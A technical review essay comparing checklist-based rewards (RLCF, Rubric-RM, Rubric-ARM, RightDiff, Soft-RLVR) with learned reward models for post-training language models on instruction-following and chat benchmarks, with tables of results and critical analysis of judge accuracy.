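The first of the two trained models learns to write such checklists from the instruction alone. The second learns to pick the better of two responses, given the instruction and a checklist. Unlike RLCF's judge, it doesn't score each checklist item. Because Rubric-RM uses checklists but learns from preferences, it is harder to treat checklists and reward models as competing approaches.

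In one example, a user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Rubric-RM's checklist included this limit as a hard rule, so its judge chose the shorter response. Two other trained judges chose a longer response that broke the limit, and one of them, RRM-7B, described both responses as within it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, took the idea further with a system called Rubric-ARM. (Most of them also worked on Rubric-RM.) In Rubric-RM the checklist writer learns by imitation and never finds out whether its checklists help the judge. Rubric-ARM starts from the same kind of imitation, then uses reinforcement learning to train both models towards one goal, which is to maximise

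P(judge's choice = preferred response)

averaged over the preference pairs, the checklists that the writer samples and the verdicts that the judge samples. The two models take turns. While the judge trains, the writer stays frozen and each instruction keeps one checklist. While the writer trains, the judge stays frozen, and a checklist earns a reward of 1 if it leads the judge to the preferred response and 0 if it doesn't.

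Rubric-ARM trains the judge before the checklist writer. Let p be the probability that the judge chooses correctly with a given checklist. When the checklist is fixed, the variance of the judge's updates is proportional to p(1 − p), so it comes only from the judge's uncertainty. When the writer trains, p also changes from one checklist to the next, which adds variance. Xu and colleagues prove that the writer's updates are noisier, but the proof needs an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients. Their experiment is more persuasive. Training the writer first lowered Rubric-ARM's average accuracy on preference benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%, and on one test of precise instruction following from 41.9% to 24.4%.

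### Do trained judges now beat prompted checklists?

Both teams used their judges to label preference pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, as in the original RLCF experiment. Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, in which the updated policy generates new pairs, the grader labels them, and the policy is trained again. The InFoBench figures in brackets are the second measurements. WildBench is another chat benchmark, covering creative writing, planning, mathematics, information seeking and coding.

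| Grader and method | IFEval mean | InFoBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.3 | 78.1 (76.0) | 42.8 | 36.2 | 48.7 |
| Skywork, one round | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 | – |
| RLCF, one round | 78.6 | 84.1 (81.5) | 48.4 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
| RLCF, iterative | 79.5 | 81.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 49.7 |
| Rubric-RM, one round | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 | 53.6 |
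| Rubric-RM, iterative | 79.4 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 42.0 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, one round | 80.4 | 83.7 | 59.5 | 42.5 | 53.7 |
| Rubric-ARM, iterative | 80.8 | 85.0 | 58.9 | 44.0 | 55.7 |

After one round, the Rubric-ARM policy scores higher than the RLCF policy in every column if the InFoBench comparison uses the second measurement. Its lead is widest on chat, where RLCF was weakest, at 11.1 points on style-controlled Arena-Hard and 5.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The Rubric-RM policy has a smaller lead over RLCF and trails it on Arena-Hard without style control, 52.9% to 54.6%.

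RLCF's most disappointing result is on IFBench, whose constraint types don't appear in IFEval. The starting model scored 28.2%, and so did the RLCF policy after one round of DPO, so that round seems to have taught the policy little about unfamiliar constraints that code can check. Rubric-RM reached 30.3%, which is only about six more prompts out of 300. Iterative training helped more, taking RLCF to 32.0%, Rubric-RM to 33.7% and Rubric-ARM to 35.4%.

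The extra rounds had mixed effects on RLCF's other scores. Its WildBench score fell from 50.5% to 49.7%, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 54.6% to 51.1% without style control but rose by six points with it. The Rubric-ARM policy improved on most measures. This could be because a trained judge stays useful for longer as the policy changes, or because Xu and colleagues tuned their own method more carefully than RLCF, which is a risk whenever researchers run the baselines themselves.

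A judge's training data can also explain some of its advantage. Liu and colleagues drew part of Rubric-RM's data from the Synthetic-IF collection, in which the preferred response passes every automatic check and the rejected one fails at least one. These pairs give a judge direct practice at the kind of constraint that IFEval tests. Rubric-ARM starts with data from the same collection. Neither RLCF nor the older reward models had this help, so the IFEval gains may come as much from the choice of data as from the checklists.

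These policy comparisons leave out FollowBench, which would be the most interesting benchmark to include because RLCF had its largest lead over reward models there. Liu et al. and Xu et al. use it to test judges, by asking them to choose between a response that meets every constraint and one that breaks some, but they don't report the trained policies' scores.

Rubric-ARM's checklist writer and judge have 8 billion parameters each, compared with 72 billion for RLCF's judge, although their base model, Qwen3-8B, is also newer. Training matters at this scale. An untrained Qwen3-8B, prompted to write checklists and judge with them, averaged 58.9% on Xu and colleagues' preference benchmarks, while Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a proprietary model with no training for this task, averaged 78.5%, so a strong prompted model can predict preferences better than a small trained judge.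 Nobody has tested a recent strong prompted model as the grader in RLCF.

### Writing the criteria after reading the responses

Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM both write the checklist before looking at the responses. In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge instead starts by listing the differences between two responses and marking each one as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, for instance, while extra length or decorative formatting is immaterial unless the user asked about it. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both responses on each criterion and picks a winner.

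In this order, a judge that already favours one response can write criteria to justify its choice. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues built the training examples in separate steps, and the model that wrote the criteria could see only the instruction and the list of differences, not the responses. During reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict receives no reward, and a correct one receives a score for how well the judge's differences and criteria match a reference list. A correct verdict reached for unsupported reasons therefore receives little. To stop the judge from listing many differences in the hope of a match, Chen and colleagues count no more claims than the reference list contains, and let each claim match only one reference item.

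The DPO policy trained on pairs labelled by the 8-billion-parameter RightDiff judge scored 56.4% on Arena-Hard and 42.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, ahead of RLCF and Rubric-RM on both. Chen and colleagues say this beats all existing reward-model baselines, but they leave the Rubric-ARM policy, which scored 57.8% and 42.5% on the same benchmarks, out of their table. They also didn't test their policy on any of the constraint benchmarks.

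The claim that RightDiff resists rewarding length is open to doubt. The length correction lowers the AlpacaEval score of the policy trained with RightDiff by 4.6 points, from 47.1% to 42.5%, and lowers the score of Skywork's policy by 3.3 points. The RLCF policy scores slightly higher with the correction. The policies trained with the three newer judges all gained a good deal from longer answers, though they still score higher than the RLCF policy after the correction.

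These comparisons favour trained judges over RLCF as Viswanathan and colleagues built it, more clearly for chat than for following constraints. They provide less evidence about ordinary learned reward models. A policy trained with Skywork, a 2024 reward model that returns a single number, scored within 0.2 points of the policy trained with Rubric-RM on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Liu and colleagues used a newer version, Skywork-Reward-V2, to rank some of their training data, but not as a grader for DPO.

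### Why do better predictors train worse policies?

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested their checklist scores on RewardBench, and the results seem to conflict with the rest of their experiment. The figures measure how often each grader preferred the better response.

| | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklist | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

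ArmoRM scored 96.9% on the ordinary Chat category, and the checklist scored 90.0%. The reward models are usually better at predicting which response people prefer, but policies trained with them were worse at following constraints than those trained with checklist feedback.

Part of the explanation is that the RewardBench test didn't use the kind of checklist that worked best in training. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote the checklists for it without reading any candidate answers. The Safety score is presumably low because the better response is often a refusal, which fails a list of things the user asked for. None of the five benchmarks in the main experiment measures safety, so an advantage there wouldn't show up in the policies' scores. On Chat Hard, the checklist beats ArmoRM.

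The later judges show the same mismatch. Chen and colleagues ran several graders on RewardBench, and the DPO results for those graders come from the experiments described above.

| Grader | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, Chat Hard | Arena-Hard after DPO | AlpacaEval after DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 76.8 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| RightDiff, 8B | 86.1 | 82.6 | 56.4 | 42.5 |
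| Rubric-RM | 82.7 | 76.2 | 52.9 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 78.3 | 81.0 | 57.8 | 42.5 |

ArmoRM has the highest overall accuracy but trained the worst policy, while Rubric-ARM, which has the lowest accuracy, trained the best policy on Arena-Hard. Rubric-ARM's overall accuracy is low mostly because it scores only 59.3% on Safety. Chat Hard accuracy is a better guide to policy quality, since the two graders that score above 80% on it trained the two best policies. But four graders are too few to establish a pattern, and Skywork doesn't fit this one, since it has the highest Chat Hard score but its policy reached only 55.1% on Arena-Hard.

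Viswanathan and colleagues note that others had already found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and its value in training. One of the papers they cite, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by Razin and colleagues (2025), looks at the problem in terms of optimisation. The basic argument concerns the spread of the rewards. In policy-gradient training, the average update is

E[ (r − r̄) ∇ log π ]

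where r is the reward for a response, r̄ is the average reward and ∇ log π is the direction that makes the response more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this update can't be larger than the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by a factor that depends only on the policy. Suppose a grader always ranks responses correctly but gives them all scores between 90.0 and 90.1. It is perfectly accurate, and the policy will hardly move. A less accurate grader with a wider spread could train a better policy in the same time.

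This explanation doesn't fit the RLCF experiment very well. DPO uses only the ranking within each pair, so the spread of the scores doesn't affect the loss. The filter before DPO only ranks the gaps, so multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't affect it either. If Skywork's rewards had been too flat to learn from, the policy trained on them would have stayed close to the starting model. Instead, it gained 11.3 points on AlpacaEval and lost 7.8 at the first level of FollowBench. Much of what the policy learned from Skywork had little to do with constraints.

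A more likely explanation is that accuracy measures how often a grader is right, whereas the filter selects pairs by the size of the gap between their scores. Skywork's gap was about 25 points in both the translation and forest examples above, so the filter would rank the two pairs about equally, but only the translation pair teaches the policy anything about following the instruction. With a checklist, the filter would probably keep the translation pair and drop the forest one. These are only two examples, though, and Viswanathan and colleagues don't report how often Skywork's largest gaps come from differences like the one between the forest sentences.

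Chen and colleagues found a related problem in the judge. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its RewardBench accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, but the share of verdicts that were correct without support in the reference evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. Accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead graders, fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. When they also rewarded the judge for matching the evidence, the unsupported share was 5.1%. A judge can therefore become more accurate on RewardBench while relying more on surface cues. They didn't train a policy with the judge rewarded only for verdicts, so it isn't known how much those cues would have harmed the policy.

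## Is a checklist better than one overall score from the same judge?

RLCF and reward models differ in both the judge and the form of its feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports two baselines that keep RLCF's judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but drop the checklist. Policies trained with either baseline did worse than RLCF's on the constraint benchmarks. Later experiments suggest that how much the checklist helps depends on the judge, and that one verdict on the whole response can work just as well if the judge is strong enough.

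### One score, four scores or a checklist

In the single-score baseline, the judge receives almost the same prompt as in RLCF but grades the whole response, and the reward is the mean of 25 scores from 0 to 100. The UltraFeedback baseline averages the judge's ratings of four fixed qualities. Training otherwise matches the main experiment, except that Viswanathan and colleagues gave the UltraFeedback baseline a lower minimum learning rate because this made it slightly stronger.

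| | Starting model | Single score | UltraFeedback | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, mean of four measures | 77.3 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 or 70.1 | 75.3 |
| FollowBench, consecutive levels (CSL) | 3.05 | 2.95 | 2.98 | 3.30 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 44.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
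| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 37.1 |

Training on the single score left the policy worse than the starting model on seven of the eight rows. Training on UltraFeedback worked better, especially on chat, and the resulting policy beat RLCF's on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

InFoBench scores rise as the judge moves from one overall grade to four ratings to a full checklist, which suggests that more criteria produce a better policy. On IFEval, however, the policy trained on UltraFeedback's four ratings scored slightly lower than the single-score one. Four fixed qualities apparently don't help a judge detect a missing keyword or a stray comma. InFoBench is also the benchmark most like RLCF's own reward.

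The published FollowBench scores contain a mistake. The single-score and UltraFeedback policies have identical hard satisfaction rates at levels 3, 4 and 5 (62.4%, 63.5% and 54.9%), which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. UltraFeedback's published mean is 72.6%, but its five levels average 70.1%. The single-score policy's mean does match its levels, so the shared figures probably belong to that policy and were entered in both rows. The 72.6% may also be an error, because it is the same as the UltraFeedback policy's soft satisfaction rate at level 5. RLCF's 75.3% is higher than either mean for UltraFeedback.

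These baselines nearly isolate the effect of splitting up the judgment, but RLCF has other advantages, such as its verifier programs. Without those programs, RLCF's hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench was 73.8%, still 3.5 points above the single-score policy's, so the programs don't explain the whole difference.

RLCF also gives the judge more information, because its candidate-based checklists draw on other models' attempts at the instruction. The direct checklists allow a fairer comparison. The policy trained on them beat the single-score policy by 8.2 points on InFoBench, 2.5 on FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate and only 0.6 on IFEval. Much of RLCF's advantage on IFEval seems to come from what the checklists contain rather than from splitting up the judgment.

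### Less noise, but credit for incomplete answers

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a checklist should give a better training signal than one overall verdict. In its method, Soft-RLVR, a judge answers "yes" or "no" to each item, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. The paper compares this with a judge that gives a single "yes" or "no" to the whole response. Its ideal reward is 1 if the response meets every item and 0 otherwise.

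The analysis uses four accuracy rates and one measure of partial success:

- p is the probability that the single judge passes a response that meets every item.
- q is the probability that the single judge fails a response that breaks at least one item.
- p′ is the probability that the item judge answers "yes" for an item that the response meets.
- q′ is the probability that the item judge answers "no" for an item that the response doesn't meet.
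- Δ, the relaxation gap, is the share of items met minus the ideal reward. It is zero for a complete success. For any other response, it equals the share of items met.

Dash and colleagues use the same policy-gradient update for both rewards, so the comparison depends only on which reward has the lower mean squared error against the ideal reward.

The single judge's verdict differs from the ideal reward by 1 when it is wrong and by 0 when it is right, so its mean squared error equals its error rate, which is 1 − p on successful responses and 1 − q on failing ones.

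The checklist's error has two parts, variance and squared bias. A yes/no verdict that is "yes" with probability μ has variance μ(1 − μ), which is at most 1/4. The average of K independent verdicts therefore has variance of at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five items and 0.025 for ten.

The bias comes from partial credit and from mistaken verdicts. On a failing response, the expected reward is

1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ

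whereas the ideal reward is zero. Even a perfect item judge, with p′ and q′ both equal to 1, gives an expected reward of Δ.

Theorem 1 in Dash and colleagues combines the two parts. If the item verdicts are independent, the checklist's error is no larger than the single judge's when either of these conditions holds:

- The response meets every item, and p′ ≥ p.
- The response fails at least one item, and (1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q.

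### Why near misses are difficult

Suppose a checklist has five items and the item judge is right 90% of the time, so p′ and q′ are both 0.9. The condition for failing responses then sets a minimum for 1 − q, the share of failures that the single judge wrongly passes. Above it, the theorem guarantees that the checklist does at least as well as the single judge.

| Items met | Expected checklist reward | Failures the single judge must wrongly pass |
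|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.10 | 6.0% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.26 | 11.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.42 | 22.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.58 | 38.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.74 | 59.8% |

The calculation gives (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)² + 0.05 = 0.118 for a response that meets one item and (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8)² + 0.05 = 0.598 for one that meets four. The checklist scores a near miss as roughly three-quarters of a success, while the ideal reward counts it as a failure. The theorem would guarantee a benefit from the checklist only if a single judge were wrong about most failures.

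Longer checklists reduce the variance, but they also give more partial credit to a response with one fault, so they don't solve this problem. When a response meets nine of ten items, the threshold rises to 69.7%. Dash and colleagues prove that if the squared bias alone is larger than 1 − q, the checklist has the larger error however many items it contains.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, partly because they use the largest possible variance, 1/(4K). In the five-item example, the actual variance is 0.018 rather than 0.05, which lowers the threshold for a near miss from 59.8% to 56.6%. A checklist has much more leeway on successful responses. If the single judge passes 90% of them, a five-item checklist's error is no larger as long as its judge recognises at least 75% of the items met.

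The theorem also assumes that the single judge has the same error rate on every failing response. In practice, a judge is presumably more likely to pass a letter with one small omission than one that ignores the whole request. If the judge wrongly passes most near misses but hardly any obvious failures, the checklist compares better with it on near misses than the judge's average error rate would suggest.

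A more basic limitation is that the theorem's ideal reward is strict success, which gives credit only to responses that meet every checklist item. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a hard prompt and none meets all five items. Under strict success, all eight receive zero, so the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. A checklist gives a response that meets four items a higher score than one that meets only one. The theorem counts this difference as error, although it may be what allows the policy to improve. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so any excess credit that all eight responses share cancels out in training, but the theorem still counts it as error.

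### Correlated errors

The reduction in variance depends on the judge making independent mistakes. If K item verdicts have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is 1 + (K − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. With five items, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the variance, and a correlation of 1 makes the average as variable as a single verdict.

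A judge's mistakes on different checklist questions could easily be correlated. A judge that misreads a paragraph may answer every question about it wrongly. It may also grade a fluent response leniently on every question, which researchers call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in twelve language models that scored several traits of the same essays. The residual correlation between a judge's trait scores averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

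If checklist verdicts had the same correlation, five of them would reduce the variance only as much as 2.4 independent ones, and no list, however long, would reduce it more than about 3.8 independent ones would. These figures are rough because essay traits aren't yes/no items, and *LLM Judges as Raters* warns that halo estimates depend heavily on how researchers calibrate them.

Using several models as judges may not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the mistakes of nine judges were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

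RLCF and its single-score baseline both average the judge's scores over 25 samples, so noise in those scores can't explain much of RLCF's advantage. More likely, the judge's average score is more accurate when the question is narrower.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally for checklists on the basis of dilution rather than noise. When a judge compares two whole responses, a difference on one item has limited influence on the verdict, and the other differences can hide it. The verdict also doesn't show which item was decisive. Judging each item separately avoids both problems at the grading stage. But RLCF and Soft-RLVR then combine the item scores into one number, so the policy still gets no direct information about which item it failed.

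### A direct test with two judges

Dash and colleagues tested their theory by training Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, with GRPO. Their 56,339 training prompts contain constraints of the same 25 types as IFEval. Programs can check all of these constraints, but the researchers kept the programs out of the main training runs and used them to measure the results. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight items. The judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-OSS-120B, gave one verdict per item or one verdict on the whole response.

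| Reward | IFEval, 20B judge | IFEval, 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| Single verdict | 80.8 | 85.6 |

The starting model scored 73.9%, and a policy trained directly on the programs' verdicts reached 88.9%. The checklist policy beat the single-verdict policy by 3.4 points with the 20B judge but was slightly behind with the 120B judge. Switching to the larger judge added 4.8 points to the single-verdict policy's score but only 0.8 to the checklist policy's, so with a checklist, the smaller judge worked nearly as well as one six times its size.

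Dash and colleagues explain that the stronger judge's overall verdicts are less noisy, which leaves less for the checklist to improve. The reversal means little, because 0.6 points is well within the error expected from a test of 541 prompts and they report only the best run from several learning rates. The 3.4-point lead is more convincing, though it also comes from one run of each method. With the 120B judge, the checklist policy still led in mathematics, scoring 90.2% on the MATH500 benchmark against 88.0%, even though the training data contained no mathematics problems.

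They also measured the four accuracy rates from the theorem on responses from the starting model, using the programs' verdicts as the truth.

| Judge | p (single, success) | p′ (item, met) | q (single, failure) | q′ (item, not met) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.477 | 0.873 | 0.662 | 0.717 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.709 | 0.712 |

The item judge was much better at recognising success, but only slightly better at recognising failure. With the 120B judge, it was hardly better.

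When the 120B judge gave a single overall verdict, it rejected 45% of the responses that met every constraint, yet training on those verdicts produced the policy with the highest IFEval score of the four. Dash and colleagues explain this with a prompt that asks for two science fiction books and their authors, and for the response to end with "Happy Reading!". A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the programs because it has two items and the right ending. The judge may reject it on the grounds that these books are political fiction. That rejection is a mistake when measured against the programs, but it could still be a useful signal for training.

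This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the link between theory and experiment. If p is low partly because the single judge evaluates more than the programs check, the large gap between p and p′ overstates how much a checklist reduces error. The item judge also had an easier test, because Dash and colleagues gave it the true constraints instead of DeepSeek-R1's checklists. Given the measured rates, the checklist should still have a large advantage on successful responses with the 120B judge, so the theorem doesn't clearly predict the tie.

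Dash and colleagues also report that 81.5% of the responses satisfy a related condition, under which the checklist's bias is no larger than the single verdict's. For a failing response, this condition is (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ ≤ q′ − q, which limits Δ to at most 0.09 with the 20B judge's rates and to less than 0.01 with the 120B judge's. If a prompt has ten or fewer constraints, a failing response can therefore satisfy the condition only by meeting none of them. The 81.5% must then consist of complete successes and complete failures, with all the near misses in the other 18.5%. This would explain why the figure is the same for both judges.

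The checklist's quality affected the results as much as the judge's size did. In shorter runs of 200 steps with the 20B judge, checklists from the untrained policy raised the policy's IFEval score only to 75.1%. DeepSeek-R1's checklists raised it to 82.4%, and the true constraints to 85.9%. Training on the single verdict reached 80.8% after 500 steps, so with this judge, it may well be better than a poor checklist.

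*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a less encouraging online comparison. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge not used in training, gave 14.4 to a policy trained on item-by-item rewards, 21.6 to one trained on a single holistic score, and 33.7 to the untrained model. By this judge's scores, both kinds of reward made the responses worse, the item-by-item reward more so.

### How accurate are judges on individual constraints?

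The theory depends on how often a judge detects that a response has failed a checklist item. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Human annotators, helped by programs for some instructions, determined whether each response met each constraint. The judges then did the same using a human-corrected checklist. In a separate test, the judges compared pairs of responses without a checklist.

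The table shows how well several judges detected broken constraints, ranked responses to the same instruction, and picked the best of eight responses. The F1 score for violations combines the share of real violations the judge found with the share of its reported violations that were real. The ranking score is a Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best-of-eight score is the average share of constraints that the chosen response met.

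| Judge | Violations, F1 | Ranking, checklist | Ranking, overall | Best of eight, checklist | Best of eight, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.744 | 0.755 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.838 | 0.857 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.817 | 0.837 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
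| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.808 | 0.803 |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in RLCF, was poor at detecting violations. Its F1 score was much higher for constraints that responses met, at 0.840, but a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.85 if all the verdicts were pooled, because the responses met 74.6% of the constraints. RLCF takes 25 numerical scores per item from the same model rather than one yes/no verdict, which may capture finer distinctions. Even so, RLCF's improvements came from a judge that misses many failures.

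Without a checklist, the same model ranked responses little better than chance. This fits the RLCF results, in which a single score from this judge made the policy worse on most benchmarks. It also fits what Dash and colleagues found, that checklists help most when the judge is weak. Every judge in the table ranked responses better with a checklist, but Gemini 3 Flash gained only 0.059, compared with 0.133 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 0.152 for GLM-4.6.

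However, the ranking test avoids the main difficulty with partial credit. Wen and colleagues kept only pairs in which one response met every constraint the other met, and at least one more. They left out pairs in which each response met a constraint the other broke, so the test can't show whether an average gives the right weight to one serious failure.

The results for picking the best of eight responses are less favourable to checklists. The four stronger models in the table all chose slightly better responses when they compared responses as a whole, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did slightly better with a checklist. The differences are at most 0.02, on 300 instructions. Ties may explain some of these differences. If a judge misses a violation, several responses can receive full marks on a checklist, and Wen and colleagues then average the quality of the tied responses. The overall method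 compares all 28 pairs, so it probably produces fewer ties.

The single-score baseline in RLCF gives each response a score, which is also harder in some ways than comparing two responses side by side. The best-of-eight results therefore don't show that a single score would do as well as a checklist.

Numerical and format constraints were easier for judges to check than constraints on style or situation. Judges also did worse when an instruction contained more constraints or when the responses came from stronger models. Wen and colleagues suggest that stronger models' responses are harder to judge because they are better and vary less. If so, grading may become harder as a policy improves, because more of its failed responses will almost meet the constraints.

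Splitting a judgment into parts doesn't always make it more accurate, even for a strong judge. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested four models on whether reference material supported an answer, using closely matched prompts to judge the answer either as a whole or claim by claim. On ASQA, a question-answering dataset, judging the whole answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate. It was also better on a second dataset, but on a third, judging claim by claim was at least as accurate for every judge. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists don't always improve a judge's evaluations.

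The ASQA result applies only indirectly to RLCF, because those judges had to divide up the answer themselves. In RLCF, the checklist is written before grading starts. This probably makes each judgment easier, but it also means the judge can't correct a checklist that leaves out something important.

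## Which failures improve, and what do verifier programs add?

RLCF's clearest advantage over reward models was on FollowBench, where it raised the hard satisfaction rate from 71.4% to 75.3%. The biggest gains came on content constraints and on instructions with five constraints, but each amounts to about eight test items. Verifier programs added little to the average, and some policies did better without them.

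### Gains by type of constraint

Jiang and colleagues sort the constraints in FollowBench by type. A content constraint narrows what the answer may cover, such as a request for Chinese films. A situation constraint adds background, for example that someone asking how to work productively at home has a small child there. A style constraint might require an answer in Shakespeare's style, and a format constraint might require a table with no more than 20 words in each explanation.

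The table gives the hard satisfaction rate for each type, averaged over the five levels.

| | Content | Format | Style | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of instructions | 125 | 150 | 150 | 110 |
| Starting model | 60.0 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork | 52.8 | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 |
| ArmoRM | 58.4 | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 |
| RLCF | 66.4 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 97.3 | 78.2 |

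RLCF improved all four types. Policies trained with the two reward models improved on format and style but got worse on content and situation.

The changes look smaller as counts than as percentages. The 6.4-point gain on content is eight instructions out of 125. Across all four types, the RLCF policy fully satisfied about 21 more of the 535 instructions than the starting model did: eight with content constraints, six with format, five with style and two with situation.

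Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that RLCF helps most with content constraints. Content did improve most in percentage points, but style had much less room to improve, because the starting model failed only 19 style instructions, compared with 50 content instructions. RLCF removed five of the style failures (about a quarter) and eight of the content failures (16%).

A score of 60% on 125 instructions has a standard error of about 4.4 points if they are independent. The instructions aren't independent, because they are 25 requests that each appear at five levels of difficulty. RLCF's content gain over the starting model could therefore be noise. Its 13.6-point lead over Skywork on content, or 17 instructions, is less likely to be noise.

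### Gains by number of constraints

Each FollowBench level has 107 instructions of these four types.

| Constraints | Hard, starting model | Hard, RLCF | Soft, starting model | Soft, RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| 5 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 79.0 | 81.0 |

The 1.2-point gain in the hard satisfaction rate at level 1 amounts to about one more instruction satisfied, and the 7.4-point gain at level 5 to about eight. The gain was 4.6 points at level 2 but 2.9 at level 4, so it doesn't grow steadily with level.

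Based on the soft satisfaction rate, the share of individual constraints met, the starting model missed about 105 of the 500 constraints in a hundred level 5 responses, and the RLCF policy missed about 95. The RLCF policy also met all five constraints in seven more responses, so most of the improvement probably came from responses that had been one or two constraints short.

At level 4, training reduced the total number of missed constraints by only about one per hundred responses, yet nearly three more responses per hundred met every constraint. The responses that still failed must therefore have missed slightly more constraints each, on average, than before. The pattern is the same at level 3.

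### Does the policy attend to the whole instruction?

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest, partly as speculation, that checklist feedback encourages a model to attend to the full instruction, while other feedback may lead it to neglect some parts. The gains at level 5 fit this idea, as does the damage the reward models did to content and situation. The nearly flat soft satisfaction rates at levels 3 and 4 fit it less well, because a policy that attended to more of each instruction should miss fewer constraints.

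The content result is also weaker support than it seems. Viswanathan and colleagues describe content constraints as qualifiers on open-ended questions. Their example is a question about how recent economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision, with an added instruction to consider inflation. Only 25 of the 125 content instructions are open-ended questions. Another 50 require extracting names or events from a document, 25 require turning data into text, and 25 require writing text that obeys a language constraint. The event-extraction prompts average 696 words, so a policy could improve on them by reading long documents more accurately.

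FollowBench's 85 "mixed" instructions would test the idea better because they combine constraints of different types, such as a keyword to include and a format for the answer. The published averages equal the mean of the four types in the table above, so they leave out the mixed category and 200 instructions about following the pattern of given examples. A more direct test would remove one constraint at a time from an instruction and check whether the policy's response changed accordingly.

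### What each grader misses

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also supports this reading with scored examples, including the Spanish translation and the sentence with "dense".

The two requirements on the translation checklist are that the text is in Spanish and that it is an accurate and complete translation. The bad response mixes a few Spanish words in capitals with scraps of English and Chinese. The single-score judge and the program gave it full marks, while the item-by-item judge and Skywork gave it zero.

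Both sentences using "dense" pass their checklist, but Skywork's scores for them are about as far apart as its scores for the two translations. There is some reason for its preference, since the second sentence's "thick, lush layer of dense vegetation" is repetitive. But the user asked only for a sentence containing the word.

Skywork therefore detected the broken response but gave equal weight to a matter of taste. The single-score judge was unreliable because it gave full marks to the garbled translation but 0.0 to the dyspraxia answer that breaks into Chinese. A program checks only the property it was written to test, so a response can pass while being useless in every other way.

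Viswanathan and colleagues say that the program and the judge make up for each other's shortcomings, but the examples show only the judge making up for the program. None shows a program catching a missing keyword or a wrong count that the judge overlooked, which is the reason for having programs. The examples also don't include a response that follows half of an instruction and ignores the rest, so they provide little evidence about whether checklists make a policy attend to the whole instruction.

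### When RLCF writes a program

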